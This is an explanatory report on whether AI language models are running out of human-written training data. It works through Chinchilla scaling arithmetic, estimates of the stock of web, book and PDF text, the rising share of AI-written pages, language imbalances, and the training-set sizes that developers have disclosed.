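# Data limits on training AI: how much human-made data exists, how much is used, and whether private data can be opened

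## What does it mean to run out of training data?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns mostly from human writing, such as web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. Developers have improved these models largely by making them bigger, giving them more text and using more computing power on each one. Computing power has grown very fast while the supply of human writing grows slowly, and since 2022 researchers have asked whether a shortage of text will eventually limit how much the models can improve.

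### What a model does with text

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model processes a huge body of text and, at every point, assigns a probability to each possible next token. A token is the unit of text a model processes, often a short word or part of a longer one. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022; heavily revised in 2024) puts the average token on ordinary web pages at a little over four characters, or about 0.8 of an English word.

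A model's parameters are the billions or trillions of adjustable numbers inside it. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts them slightly so that the model would have given a higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. The aim is to lower the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token. A loss of 1.94, for instance, means the model is on average as unsure as someone choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

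Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a training run takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Dataset size is the number of tokens in one model's training set, counting repeated text once, and the data stock is the total number of tokens of a given kind that exist. A shortage begins when dataset size approaches the data stock. Developers can also train on the same text more than once, and each full pass is called an epoch, but the rule below assumes that each token is used only once.

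### How loss depends on size and text

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at the AI company DeepMind, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, on between 5 and 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are fitted constants: E is about 1.69, A 406.4, B 410.7, a 0.34 and b 0.28.

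E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because even a perfect model trained on unlimited text could not reliably predict which of several good words an author will pick next. A/N^a is the penalty for the model's limited size, and it shrinks as N grows. B/D^b is the penalty for training on a limited amount of text.

DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25, or about 1.99. Hoffmann and colleagues then used roughly the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Chinchilla's smaller size raises the predicted loss slightly, but its additional training data lowers it by more. Chinchilla also beat Gopher on nearly every task they tested.

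The formula also gives "running out" an exact meaning. If D stops growing, a developer can still add parameters and push A/N^a towards zero, but the loss cannot fall below E + B/D^b. In the formula, only more text can lower that limit, and halving the data term, B/D^b, takes about twelve times as many tokens.

### How much text a training run needs

Training costs about six operations per parameter per token, so the compute of a run is

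C = 6ND

With compute C fixed, adding parameters to a model means training it on fewer tokens. The split between parameters and tokens that gives the lowest loss is called compute-optimal. Hoffmann and colleagues looked for it in three ways. They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time, trained models of many sizes on nine fixed compute budgets, and minimised the fitted formula. All three methods showed that, as compute increases, the optimal model size and number of tokens grow at nearly the same rate. The resulting rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, or D = 20N.

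Substituting N = D/20 into C = 6ND gives C = 6D²/20, and therefore

D = √(20C/6)

For a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, twenty times the compute divided by six is about 1.7 × 10²⁹. The square root of that is about 4 × 10¹⁴, so the run would use about 400 trillion tokens to train a model of about 20 trillion parameters. Villalobos and colleagues single out this case in their 2024 revision because 400 trillion tokens is also roughly their estimate of the effective stock of text on the indexed web. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, estimated that a person would need 170,000 years to read 10 trillion tokens. At that rate, reading 400 trillion would take nearly seven million years.

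The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is calibrated from experiments and does not follow neatly from the fitted constants, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues point out in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The three methods used to estimate it also disagreed somewhat. For Gopher's compute budget, the first method put the best model at 67 billion parameters and the third at 40 billion, or about 60 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues rebuilt part of the original data to investigate such inconsistencies in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues found that the published parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that the best ratio stayed close to 20 whichever reading they used.

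A bigger qualification is that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter may not hold for mixture-of-experts models, which split their parameters into blocks ("experts") and activate only a few of them for each token. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) concludes that the best number of tokens per active parameter rises as developers add experts. With compute fixed, however, the amount of text needed grows only with the square root of this ratio, so a ratio of 60 would call for about 1.7 times as much text as a ratio of 20.

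### Why developers use more text than the rule prescribes

The compute-optimal rule minimises loss for a given training budget but doesn't account for the compute used to run the model afterwards. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and each token the model reads or writes in use takes about 2N more. If a model will be heavily used, its developer can reduce total compute by making it smaller and training it on more text to make up for the lost quality. This deliberate choice is called overtraining.

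*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) shows that a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model, and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens over its life, can save 17% of total compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data instead. Across 47 models, the researchers saw no plateau in the loss, even at 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest, though gains at the highest ratios came more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary runs predicts.

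Practice moved quickly, as figures from van Duijn and colleagues and, for the larger Llama 3, from Villalobos and colleagues show:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | about 1 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | about 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | about 286 |
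| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | about 214 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | about 1,875 |

The most recent survey, in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026), covers 257 models. The median for ordinary models is about 6,800 tokens per parameter below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 between 1 and 10 billion, and 210 between 10 and 100 billion. The degree of overtraining clearly falls as models get larger and each extra token takes more compute. Mixture-of-experts models have a median of 1,640 tokens per active parameter, but their overtraining is harder to judge because their best ratio is probably above 20.

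Overtraining makes text run out sooner. With r tokens per parameter, the derivation above gives D = √(rC/6). Training at five times the compute-optimal ratio therefore takes √5, or about 2.2, times as much text for the same compute. The run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would then need about 900 trillion tokens.

### The mismatch, and when people noticed it

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) says that web text grows by 3% a year, while the compute developers use for pretraining quadruples. The compute figure rests on work by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. In 2024, Epoch AI recommended an annual growth factor of 4 to 5. As of November 5, 2026, its *Trends in AI* gives a factor of 5 for the leading language models since 2020.

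The two rates are not directly comparable, because the text a run needs rises only with the square root of its compute, so four times the compute calls for twice the text. Even so, after five years at these rates a compute-optimal run would need 32 times as many tokens, while the web would hold only 16% more. The growth rate of web text is the less certain figure. Nicola Jones, in a December 2024 feature for Nature, *The AI revolution is running out of data*, reports only that it is less than 10% a year, but even a full 10% would add just 61% over five years.

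Before 2022 there was less reason to worry about running out of training data. The guidance at the time, from a 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues, was to put most new compute into bigger models, with only 1.8 times as much text for ten times the compute. Most of the largest models were trained on about 300 billion tokens. In March 2022, the Chinchilla paper by Hoffmann and colleagues raised that 1.8 to about 3.2 and described the data its larger projected models would need as "far beyond what is currently used". A blog post called "Chinchilla's wild implications" then argued that training data would soon become the bottleneck.

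Villalobos and colleagues, at Epoch AI, followed in the autumn with the first version of their paper, which compared projected dataset sizes with projected stocks of data. Their summary of it, *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), describes a possible shift from compute limiting progress to data limiting it. They called their assumptions unrealistic, and some of their team, when polled, put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at about 20%.

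### Three different shortages

People who say that AI is running out of data may have any of three situations in mind.

There may be too few tokens in total. This is the shortage in the arithmetic above, which compares the required D with the stock. It would arise even if every page were well written and free to use.

There may be too few good tokens. The constants in the loss formula depend on the data used to fit them, so D does not stand for just any text. A trillion tokens of spam would not lower the loss as much as a trillion tokens of textbooks might. Nobody has a settled measure of quality, so in 2022 Villalobos and colleagues used a working definition in which good text has passed some filter for usefulness, such as peer review, Wikipedia's editors, or the votes of many readers. They found that about half the text in well-regarded training sets was web text and other user-written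 material, much of it filtered, and most of the rest was books and scientific papers. In that first version of their forecast, they expected good text to run short years, possibly decades, before text in general.

There may also be plenty of good tokens that developers cannot reach. Website owners can tell crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training sets, to stay away. Nature reports an audit by Shayne Longpre and colleagues of the most heavily used, best-quality web sources in three common training sets. The share of tokens under such restrictions rose from less than 3% in 2023 to between 20% and 33% in 2024. The text still existed, but owners had become less willing to let crawlers take it. A licence or a court ruling could change access again without adding to the total amount of text.

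The kinds of data in this debate also differ in who can access them. Public data is anything that anyone can open without special permission, such as a Wikipedia article. Being able to open a page does not determine who may train on it. A newspaper story can be open to every reader and still be under copyright and closed to crawlers.

Private data, such as WhatsApp messages, exists in digital form but is not open to the public. The company that holds such data may be able to train on it when its competitors cannot, and companies' policies on this differ. Jones found in 2024 that the video-call firm Zoom ruled out training on customers' content, while the transcription service Otter trained on recordings and transcripts after removing identifying details.

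Dormant data is data that someone holds but nobody uses. A town archive's boxes of letters are dormant if no one has scanned them, and so are the files on a closed company's servers. Some dormant data is also private, like the company's files, but the letters may be open to any visitor who asks. Counts of web pages or messages leave out unscanned paper. Villalobos and colleagues project a date when text will run out, but their projection covers only public text.

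## How much usable human-made data is there?

Villalobos and colleagues put the usable stock of public text at about 300 to 400 trillion tokens. Because nobody can count it directly, they estimated how much text is on the web, subtracted the share too poor to train on, and multiplied the remainder to account for developers being able to train on good text more than once.

### Counting pages

They started with the indexed web, meaning the pages that a search engine can return, and used Google's index as a proxy for it. To estimate the index's size, they chose 100 words ranging from common to rare and measured how often each appears in a large sample of cleaned web pages. Then they looked up how many results Google reports for each word. If a word appears on one in a thousand pages in the sample and Google reports 250 million results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The estimates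 from the 100 words varied widely, with a median of 250 billion pages and a 95% interval of 100 to 1,200 billion.

The length of a typical page came from Common Crawl, an open archive that a foundation has built from repeated scans of the web since 2008. Its average page held about 6,100 bytes of plain text in 2013 and 8,200 in 2021, so they used 7,000. A token takes up about 4 bytes, which gives

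250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Their published estimate is higher, at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. It is the median of a simulation that draws each input at random from a range instead of fixing it at its best value. The ranges for token length and number of pages both raise the simulated total. A token might be as short as 2 bytes or as long as 5, and going from 4 bytes to 2 doubles the number of tokens, while going from 4 to 5 removes only a fifth of them. The number of pages might be almost five times the best value but is unlikely to be less than two-fifths of it.

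### Counting writers

As a check, Villalobos and colleagues used the user statistics of major platforms to estimate that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. They assumed that the average user writes the same amount every year, scaled the 2024 figure by the number of internet users in each earlier year, and added up the years. The total is 3,100 trillion tokens, or roughly a decade of writing at the 2024 rate.

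This is six times the estimate for the indexed web, largely because it includes posts on platforms that search engines cannot reach. They treat it as an upper bound on the indexed web. Their full set of estimates, before any adjustment for quality or repetition, is:

| Stock | Trillions of tokens | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
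| Whole web | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |
| Images | 300 | none given |
| Video | 1,350 | none given |

The figures for images and video are text equivalents, and they are much rougher. People take a trillion or two pictures a year, so ten years of pictures at 30 tokens each comes to a few hundred trillion tokens. One estimate is that a picture holds at least as much information as 3 tokens of text, while image models often use hundreds of tokens to represent a picture. The value of 30 is a compromise between the two.

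Villalobos and colleagues' table lists 1,350 trillion tokens for video, a figure that is hard to reproduce. They start from the 500 hours of video uploaded to YouTube every minute, or about a trillion seconds a year. They count each second as 30 tokens, assume ten years of uploads, and scale up from YouTube's 7% share of internet traffic. Those inputs give about 4,000 trillion tokens, while 10 tokens per second would give the 1,350 trillion in the table. If most of the useful information in video is speech, which they put at no more than 4 or 5 tokens per second, the total drops to around 600 trillion. Nobody has measured how many useful tokens a second of video contains, so video might hold about as much as the indexed web or eight times as much.

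### From raw text to usable text

Much of the web is spam, boilerplate and near-copies. Villalobos and colleagues weighed conflicting studies and judged that developers can use between 10% and 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without noticeably hurting their models. In one of these studies, Penedo and colleagues built a strong training set in 2023 with filters that removed only about 30% of the text. In another from the same year, Marion and colleagues got their best results from a tenth of the raw crawl, and using more of the remainder seemed to help no more than repeating that tenth.

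The other adjustment is for repetition. A model can learn from repeated passes over the same text, though it learns less each time, following a law explained in a later section. Experiments suggested that many passes could be as useful as having 3 to 15 times as much unique text. Reaching the top of that range would take a very wasteful training run, so the estimate caps the multiplier at 5.

With middling values, a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens, or about 100 trillion, is good, unique text. Multiplying by 3 or 4 to account for repeated training on the same text gives an "effective stock" of 300 to 400 trillion. The paper uses the higher figure, while the summary that Villalobos and colleagues published alongside it gives about 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. Most of the effective stock therefore comes from counting repeated use of the same text.

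The same two adjustments, rather than people writing more, explain almost all of the increase in the estimate since 2022, when the group counted only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text. The group had assumed an even mix of web text and scarcer curated text, such as books. After researchers showed that well-filtered web text could match or beat curated text, the estimate grew fivefold. Allowing for repetition multiplied it by another 2 to 5.

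### How reliable the inputs are

Google's index is a convenient but rough proxy for the indexed web. The estimate uses result counts from Google's API. Counts on the ordinary search page are about half as large, so using them would have roughly halved the estimate. Villalobos and colleagues expect the size of Google's index to match that of the indexed web only to within a factor of 2 to 5.

The index also seems to have stayed roughly the same size for a decade, although the number of internet users grows by about 1.8% a year and Wikipedia by 2.6%. Old pages may be disappearing as fast as new ones arrive, since 2% to 16% of links stop working each year. Google may also be keeping its index at a fixed size by dropping the least useful pages, in which case the missing text is mostly poor. Or both Google and Common Crawl may overlook growth outside the West, where most new internet users live,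 which would be more serious because it would leave out good text too. The forecast assumes that the stock grows by 0 to 10% a year. Growth of 20% a year for ten years would make it only about 2.5 times as large as growth of 10% would, and the training sets of leading models have historically grown by that factor in a single year.

Common Crawl may not be representative of the web either. About 45% of its pages are in English, but the Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity in the Internet puts the English share of web content at around 20%. If the observatory is right, the indexed web is 2.25 times as large as the estimate.

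Even the amount of text on a page is uncertain. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that only 58% of Common Crawl's page captures since 2019 contain at least 500 characters of main text. The rest are mostly login screens, menus and the like. Developers use extraction programs to separate the main text from this clutter, but their results differ. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) compared three of these programs on the same 10,000 files from a late-2025 crawl. Two produced about 279 billion tokens each, and the third produced only 137 billion. A small model trained on the English part of the shortest output scored highest, so some of the extra tokens were probably clutter.

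The share of text worth keeping is the least certain input, because there is no settled measure of quality. In practice, researchers compare datasets by how well models trained on them do in tests. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared many filters this way and found that human judgements of quality helped little. Small changes to the filter moved a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, from 35% to 44%. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) found that two popular automatic filters each caught only about 10% of the high-quality text.

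How much text is worth keeping also depends on the length of the training run, which a fixed share of 10% to 40% doesn't account for. When Su and colleagues trained a model on 1 trillion tokens, a strict selection of their data gave an MMLU score of 59%, compared with 53% for the full set. But a 15-trillion-token run would have to repeat a small, strict selection many times, and at some point new text of middling quality becomes more useful than another pass over excellent text.

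### What dataset builders have found

Since 2024, several groups have published the datasets they built from Common Crawl, so we can compare the estimate with text actually collected. The largest, DCLM-Pool (Li and colleagues), holds 240 trillion tokens from 200 billion documents, covering everything Common Crawl had gathered before 2023.

That is far more than the 130 trillion tokens in the table above, but DCLM-Pool includes a page again each time the crawler returned to it. *Krutrim LLM* (2024) notes that about 2 billion of the 3 billion pages in a typical crawl also appear in earlier ones. DCLM-Pool's documents average 1,200 tokens. At that length, the 75 billion distinct web addresses in Common Crawl would hold about 90 trillion tokens, reasonably close to the table's 130 trillion.

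Cleaning shrinks the pool drastically. Li and colleagues kept 3.8 trillion tokens as their recommended training set, DCLM-Baseline, and Su and colleagues estimate that only about 1 trillion of those are unique. FineWeb, another widely used set of English web text, now holds more than 18.5 trillion tokens according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), but it too contains many repeats. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that keeping only one copy of each web address cut a 20-trillion-token version to 5.6 trillion. Removing repeated lines instead left between 2.9 and 4.4 trillion. Neither step improved the models trained on the data, so FineWeb's makers published the larger version.

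Su and colleagues set out to keep as much good text as possible. They obtained 4.4 trillion unique English tokens from 99 Common Crawl snapshots taken between 2013 and 2024, and added 1.9 trillion tokens of model-written text. Theirs is the best attempt to collect this text, but the 4.4 trillion tokens fall short of the 6 to 23 trillion expected if 45% of Common Crawl's 130 trillion tokens are English and 10% to 40% of those are usable.

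The 4.4 trillion can be scaled up to estimate the total for the indexed web. The indexed web is about four times as large as Common Crawl, and English makes up between 20% and 45% of it. If the rest of the web is about as usable as the English part of Common Crawl, the indexed web holds between 40 and 90 trillion tokens of good, unique text. The allowance for repetition raises that to roughly 120 to 350 trillion. This estimate from the open datasets therefore fits the lower half of the published interval much better than the upper half. Better filters could raise the figure somewhat. Gowtham and colleagues kept 50 billion tokens from a single crawl where the DataComp-LM method kept 40 billion, and models trained on their selection scored slightly higher.

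Most of these datasets also ignore some good text, such as that in PDF files. Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, turned to PDFs after it had "effectively exhausted" Common Crawl's ordinary web pages (*FinePDFs*, 2025). PDFs make up only 0.6% of the crawl, but they tend to be long, dense documents such as reports and manuals, and they yielded more than 3 trillion tokens. Common Crawl had cut many of them short to fit a file-size limit, so the team tried to download 303 million files again. Only 162 million were still available, which suggests that lost pages offset much of the web's growth.

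Books add relatively little. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) covers about a million scanned volumes from Harvard Library, which contain 242 billion tokens, or about 240,000 per volume. HathiTrust, a digital library shared by more than ninety institutions, held 14.7 million volumes in October 2016, according to *Multi-level computational methods for interdisciplinary research in the HathiTrust Digital Library* (2017). At the Harvard average, those volumes would contain about 3.5 trillion tokens, including 1.4 trillion in the 5.7 million volumes in the public domain. Program code is scarcer still, and Li and colleagues list one large open collection at 900 billion tokens. Text free of copyright worries is also limited. *Announcing Common Corpus*, by Stasenko and Langlais, describes the largest fully open dataset, which contains just over 2 trillion tokens from books, newspapers, legal documents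 and other texts.

| Dataset | Contents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Pool | All Common Crawl text before 2023, unfiltered | 240 trillion |
| FineWeb | Filtered English web text, with repeats | over 18.5 trillion |
| Nemotron-CC | Filtered English web text, without repeats or model-written text | 4.4 trillion |
| DCLM-Baseline | Strict selection from DCLM-Pool | 3.8 trillion (about 1 trillion unique) |
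| FinePDFs | PDF files in more than 1,000 languages | over 3 trillion |
| Common Corpus | Text under permissive licences | over 2 trillion |
| Institutional Books | Scanned library volumes | 242 billion |

### How much of the web people no longer write

Counts of web pages include machine-written pages, which hardly mattered before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 but do now. Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026 and checked them with software that detects AI-written text. Such software makes many mistakes, so they measured how often it wrongly flags human writing by testing it on pages from before 2022, when almost nothing on the web was machine-written. They also measured how often it misses AI writing, using texts of known origin. After correcting for both errors, they estimate that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text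 that AI had written or edited. The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center reported in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* that 10% of English pages collected in July 2026 showed significant signs of AI authorship. Visokay and colleagues, who used the same archive and one of the same detectors, found 33% for pages entirely in English. In their tests, the detector caught about 72% of fully AI-written English text. Correcting for that would raise the 10% to only 14%, so missed cases explain only part of the gap. The rest probably reflects how much AI editing each team required before counting a page.

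The studies agree more closely on newly published pages. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled English pages from the Internet Archive and classified about 35% of those published by mid-2025 as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Bestvater and colleagues found AI authorship in over a third of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release, but Pew Research Center cautions that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date and that these are not a random sample.

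The spread of AI text doesn't affect the human text already in archives, and most of the crawls behind the datasets above predate ChatGPT. But a forecast that adds a few per cent of new human text every year may now be too high. If the number of web pages rises by 10% a year, the most that the forecast allows, and the AI share keeps climbing by 8 percentage points a year, the number of pages without AI text would fall slightly each year. After the first year, it would drop from 76% of today's total number of pages to about 75%. Some of the pages with AI text would still contain a good deal of human writing, because the measure includes pages that people wrote and AI edited.

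AI text is also unevenly spread. Visokay and colleagues found it on 29.5% of .com pages but only about 6% of .edu and .gov pages, and it was more than twice as common on the least-linked sites as on the most prominent ones. The new pages may also add less variety, since Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were. A later section covers whether such text helps or harms a model trained on it.

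### Why some languages run short first

The amount of text on the web varies greatly by language, which a single total doesn't show. According to Visokay and colleagues, 36% of Common Crawl's text pages in August 2026 were entirely in English, 25% mixed English with other languages, and 37% contained no English and were divided among all other languages.

Usable web text is much scarcer in Chinese than in English. According to figures from the internet tracker W3Techs, cited in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, compared with 49% for English, 6% for Spanish and 5% for Japanese. By the estimate for the indexed web, that is about 6.6 trillion tokens of Chinese. If quality filtering keeps a fifth, 1.3 trillion remain, and repeating them in training raises the effective stock to perhaps 5 trillion. Even under the most generous assumptions,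 where filtering keeps 40% and repetition multiplies the stock by 5, the total is about 13 trillion tokens, less than the 15 trillion in Llama 3's training set. The same method gives English an effective stock of roughly 150 to 200 trillion.

The calculation is crude. Tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, cut Chinese into shorter pieces than English, often 2 or 3 bytes long, so the number of tokens could be up to twice as high without the text containing more information. Google and Common Crawl may also miss many Chinese pages. Much Chinese writing is on platforms such as WeChat and Douyin, which, according to Stan, do not share their data with outside developers.

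Chinese developers can fill much of the gap with English text, because a model can learn facts and reasoning in one language and use them in another. But English text covers Chinese idiom, law, local news and everyday life less well. For those subjects, developers need Chinese text that is on closed platforms or not yet in any dataset. China's government plans to build national datasets.

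## How much of it is already used, and when would the rest run out?

The largest text-only training set that a developer has disclosed is the one Alibaba used for Qwen3 in April 2025, at about 36 trillion tokens. The later models in the table below all used less. Villalobos and colleagues' estimates put 36 trillion tokens at 7% of the raw text on the indexed web, but between 18% and 71% of the text there that is good enough to train on.

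### What developers have disclosed

Most of the figures below for models up to August 2025 come from a database kept by Epoch AI. The total for Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, comes from the paper *Kimi K2* (2025). The 2026 figures come from DeepSeek's description of its V4 models, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), *Motif 3* (2026), the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) and a model page by NVIDIA. OpenAI has never published a figure for GPT-4, so that row is an estimate.

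| Model | Developer | Date | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | about 13 trillion (estimate) |
| Qwen-72B | Alibaba | November 2023 | 3 trillion |
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | April 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | September 2024 | 18 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 14.8 trillion |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (preview) | Meta | April 2025 | 30 trillion |
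| Qwen3 | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion |
| GLM 4.5 | Zhipu AI | August 2025 | 23 trillion |
| Trinity Large | Arcee | February 2026 | 17 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | over 32 trillion |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Microsoft | 2026 | 30 trillion |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | NVIDIA | August 2026 | over 20 trillion |
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies | August 2026 | 12.5 trillion |
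| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | August 2026 | 8.2 trillion |

These totals don't all measure the same thing. Tokenisers differ, and the text that Motif 3's tokeniser splits into 12.5 trillion tokens would make more than 15 trillion with some others. Llama 4 Behemoth's total includes images and video as well as text. So does the higher total for Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model in the same family, which Meta's model card gives as about 40 trillion tokens. Several totals also include text written by other models. According to a tracker kept by Eric Tramel, the dataset for Trinity Large included over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, which would leave at most 9 trillion of its 17 trillion from people. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) notes that Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, in 119 languages, also included synthetic data but doesn't give the amount, so Qwen3's total is an upper limit on the human-written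 text in its training set.

### What one training set contained

Repetition also inflates the totals, and Microsoft's figures show by how much. Microsoft AI used no model-written text in pretraining and tried to remove any that its crawler had picked up. Its 30 trillion training tokens break down as follows, where "passes" is the average number of times the model trained on each token that Microsoft held:

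| Kind of text | Unique tokens held | Training tokens | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.4 trillion | 16.4 trillion | 2.22 |
| Science and engineering | 2.2 trillion | 4.7 trillion | 2.17 |
| Mathematics | 0.3 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 5.28 |
| Books and journals | 0.6 trillion | 0.9 trillion | 1.65 |
| PDFs | 2.7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 0.53 |
| General web text | 8.1 trillion | 4.5 trillion | 0.55 |
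| Other languages | 8.1 trillion | 0.5 trillion | 0.06 |

For each kind of data, the number of different tokens the model trained on cannot exceed the number Microsoft held or the total number used in training. Adding up the smaller number in each row gives about 17 trillion, so at least 13 trillion of the 30 trillion training tokens were repeats. The model then trained on a further 3.55 trillion tokens, but these came from the same collection.

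Microsoft ran short of text on some subjects but not of text overall. It trained on its mathematics text more than five times on average, with a limit of eight passes for any one dataset, and left at least 3.6 trillion tokens of general web text unused. The team chose this mix because it gave the lowest loss on private tests weighted towards the abilities they wanted. For a developer who mainly wants a model that can program and do mathematics, the amount of good text on those subjects matters more than the total amount of web text.

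Microsoft's 7.4 trillion tokens of code are about eight times the 900 billion in the large open collection that Li and colleagues listed. A company with its own crawler and the money to buy data can gather far more than public collections contain.

### What the closed laboratories might be using

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI do not publish the sizes of the training sets behind their leading models, but outsiders can estimate them from training compute using the compute-optimal rule. Villalobos and colleagues put GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra at around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, which gives about 13 trillion tokens for each model.

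That estimate is loose even for GPT-4, the most studied of these models. Epoch AI's database lists GPT-4's compute as 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which gives 8.4 trillion tokens under the same rule, but it lists the training set as 4.9 trillion tokens. Some of the database's older entries seem to count words rather than tokens. For example, it lists 9 trillion for DBRX, a Databricks model whose reported total is 12 trillion tokens. At the same ratio, 4.9 trillion words would be about 6.5 trillion tokens. GPT-4's training set could plausibly have been from 5 to 13 trillion tokens.

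The range is much wider for newer models. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of that size would use 41 trillion tokens. But Microsoft trained its mixture-of-experts model on about 860 tokens per active parameter, and at that ratio the run would use some 270 trillion, close to the whole effective stock. Both estimates are too high if a large part of the compute went to training after pretraining. Based on compute alone, Grok 4's training set could therefore have been no larger than Qwen3's or several times as large.

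Epoch AI's database has one entry far above the disclosed figures, 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released with open weights in August 2025. OpenAI did not publish that number. It appears to come from dividing an estimate of the model's compute, 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by six operations per token for each of its roughly 5 billion active parameters. If so, the calculation assumes that all of the compute went to pretraining, and it does not show how much of the text was repeated or synthetic.

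### Why people say both "a few per cent" and "most of it"

A training set of 30 trillion tokens can look like a tiny or a very large share of the supply, depending on which stock one divides by:

| Stock | Trillions of tokens | Share taken by 30 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Whole web, raw | 3,100 | 1% |
| Indexed web, raw | 510 | 6% |
| Effective stock, counting repeated use | 300 to 400 | 8% to 10% |
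| Common Crawl, raw | 130 | 23% |
| Good, unique text on the indexed web | 51 to 204 | 15% to 59% |
| The same, scaled up from open datasets | 40 to 90 | 33% to 75% |

Models have used an estimated 15% to 59% of the usable text. The range reflects uncertainty about how much web text is usable, and a middle estimate of about 100 trillion tokens gives 30%. Figures of a few per cent come from dividing by raw totals, which include the spam and near-copies that every developer throws away, while claims that models have used most of the text rely on a low estimate of how much good text there is.

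Even 30% is probably too high for human-written web text, because training totals also include code, books, repeats and often synthetic data. About 9 trillion of the 17 trillion different tokens in Microsoft's run were neither code nor from books and journals. That is 4% to 17% of the good text on the indexed web. The amount rises to about 21 trillion, or 10% to 42%, if we include what Microsoft held but left out of the run.

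The smaller shares better indicate how much web text a developer could still add, but they are unreliable for particular subjects or languages. Microsoft had no reserve of unused mathematics comparable to its reserve of web text, and a developer working mainly in Chinese could use up the good Chinese text on the open web with a training set of ordinary size.

### How the forecast works

Villalobos and colleagues defined exhaustion as the point at which developers train a model on a dataset as large as the entire effective stock of public text. Every developer could still use that text, but there would be no larger supply of the same kind for training the next model.

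The projection of when the data would run out combines two forecasts of dataset size. The first is based on a straight line fitted to the logarithm of dataset size over time, for about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. The slope was 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, which means datasets grew by a factor of 2.4 every year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.0). Starting from 10 trillion tokens, a typical size for the largest datasets at the time of the forecast, this trend leads to more than a quadrillion tokens by the end of the decade.

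That trend can continue only if computing power keeps growing, so the other forecast starts from compute. It takes an earlier projection of the largest training run in each future year, which allows for limits on chips, electricity and spending, and uses the compute-optimal rule to estimate how many tokens each run would use. The projected token count stays close to the historical trend until about 2030, then grows more slowly.

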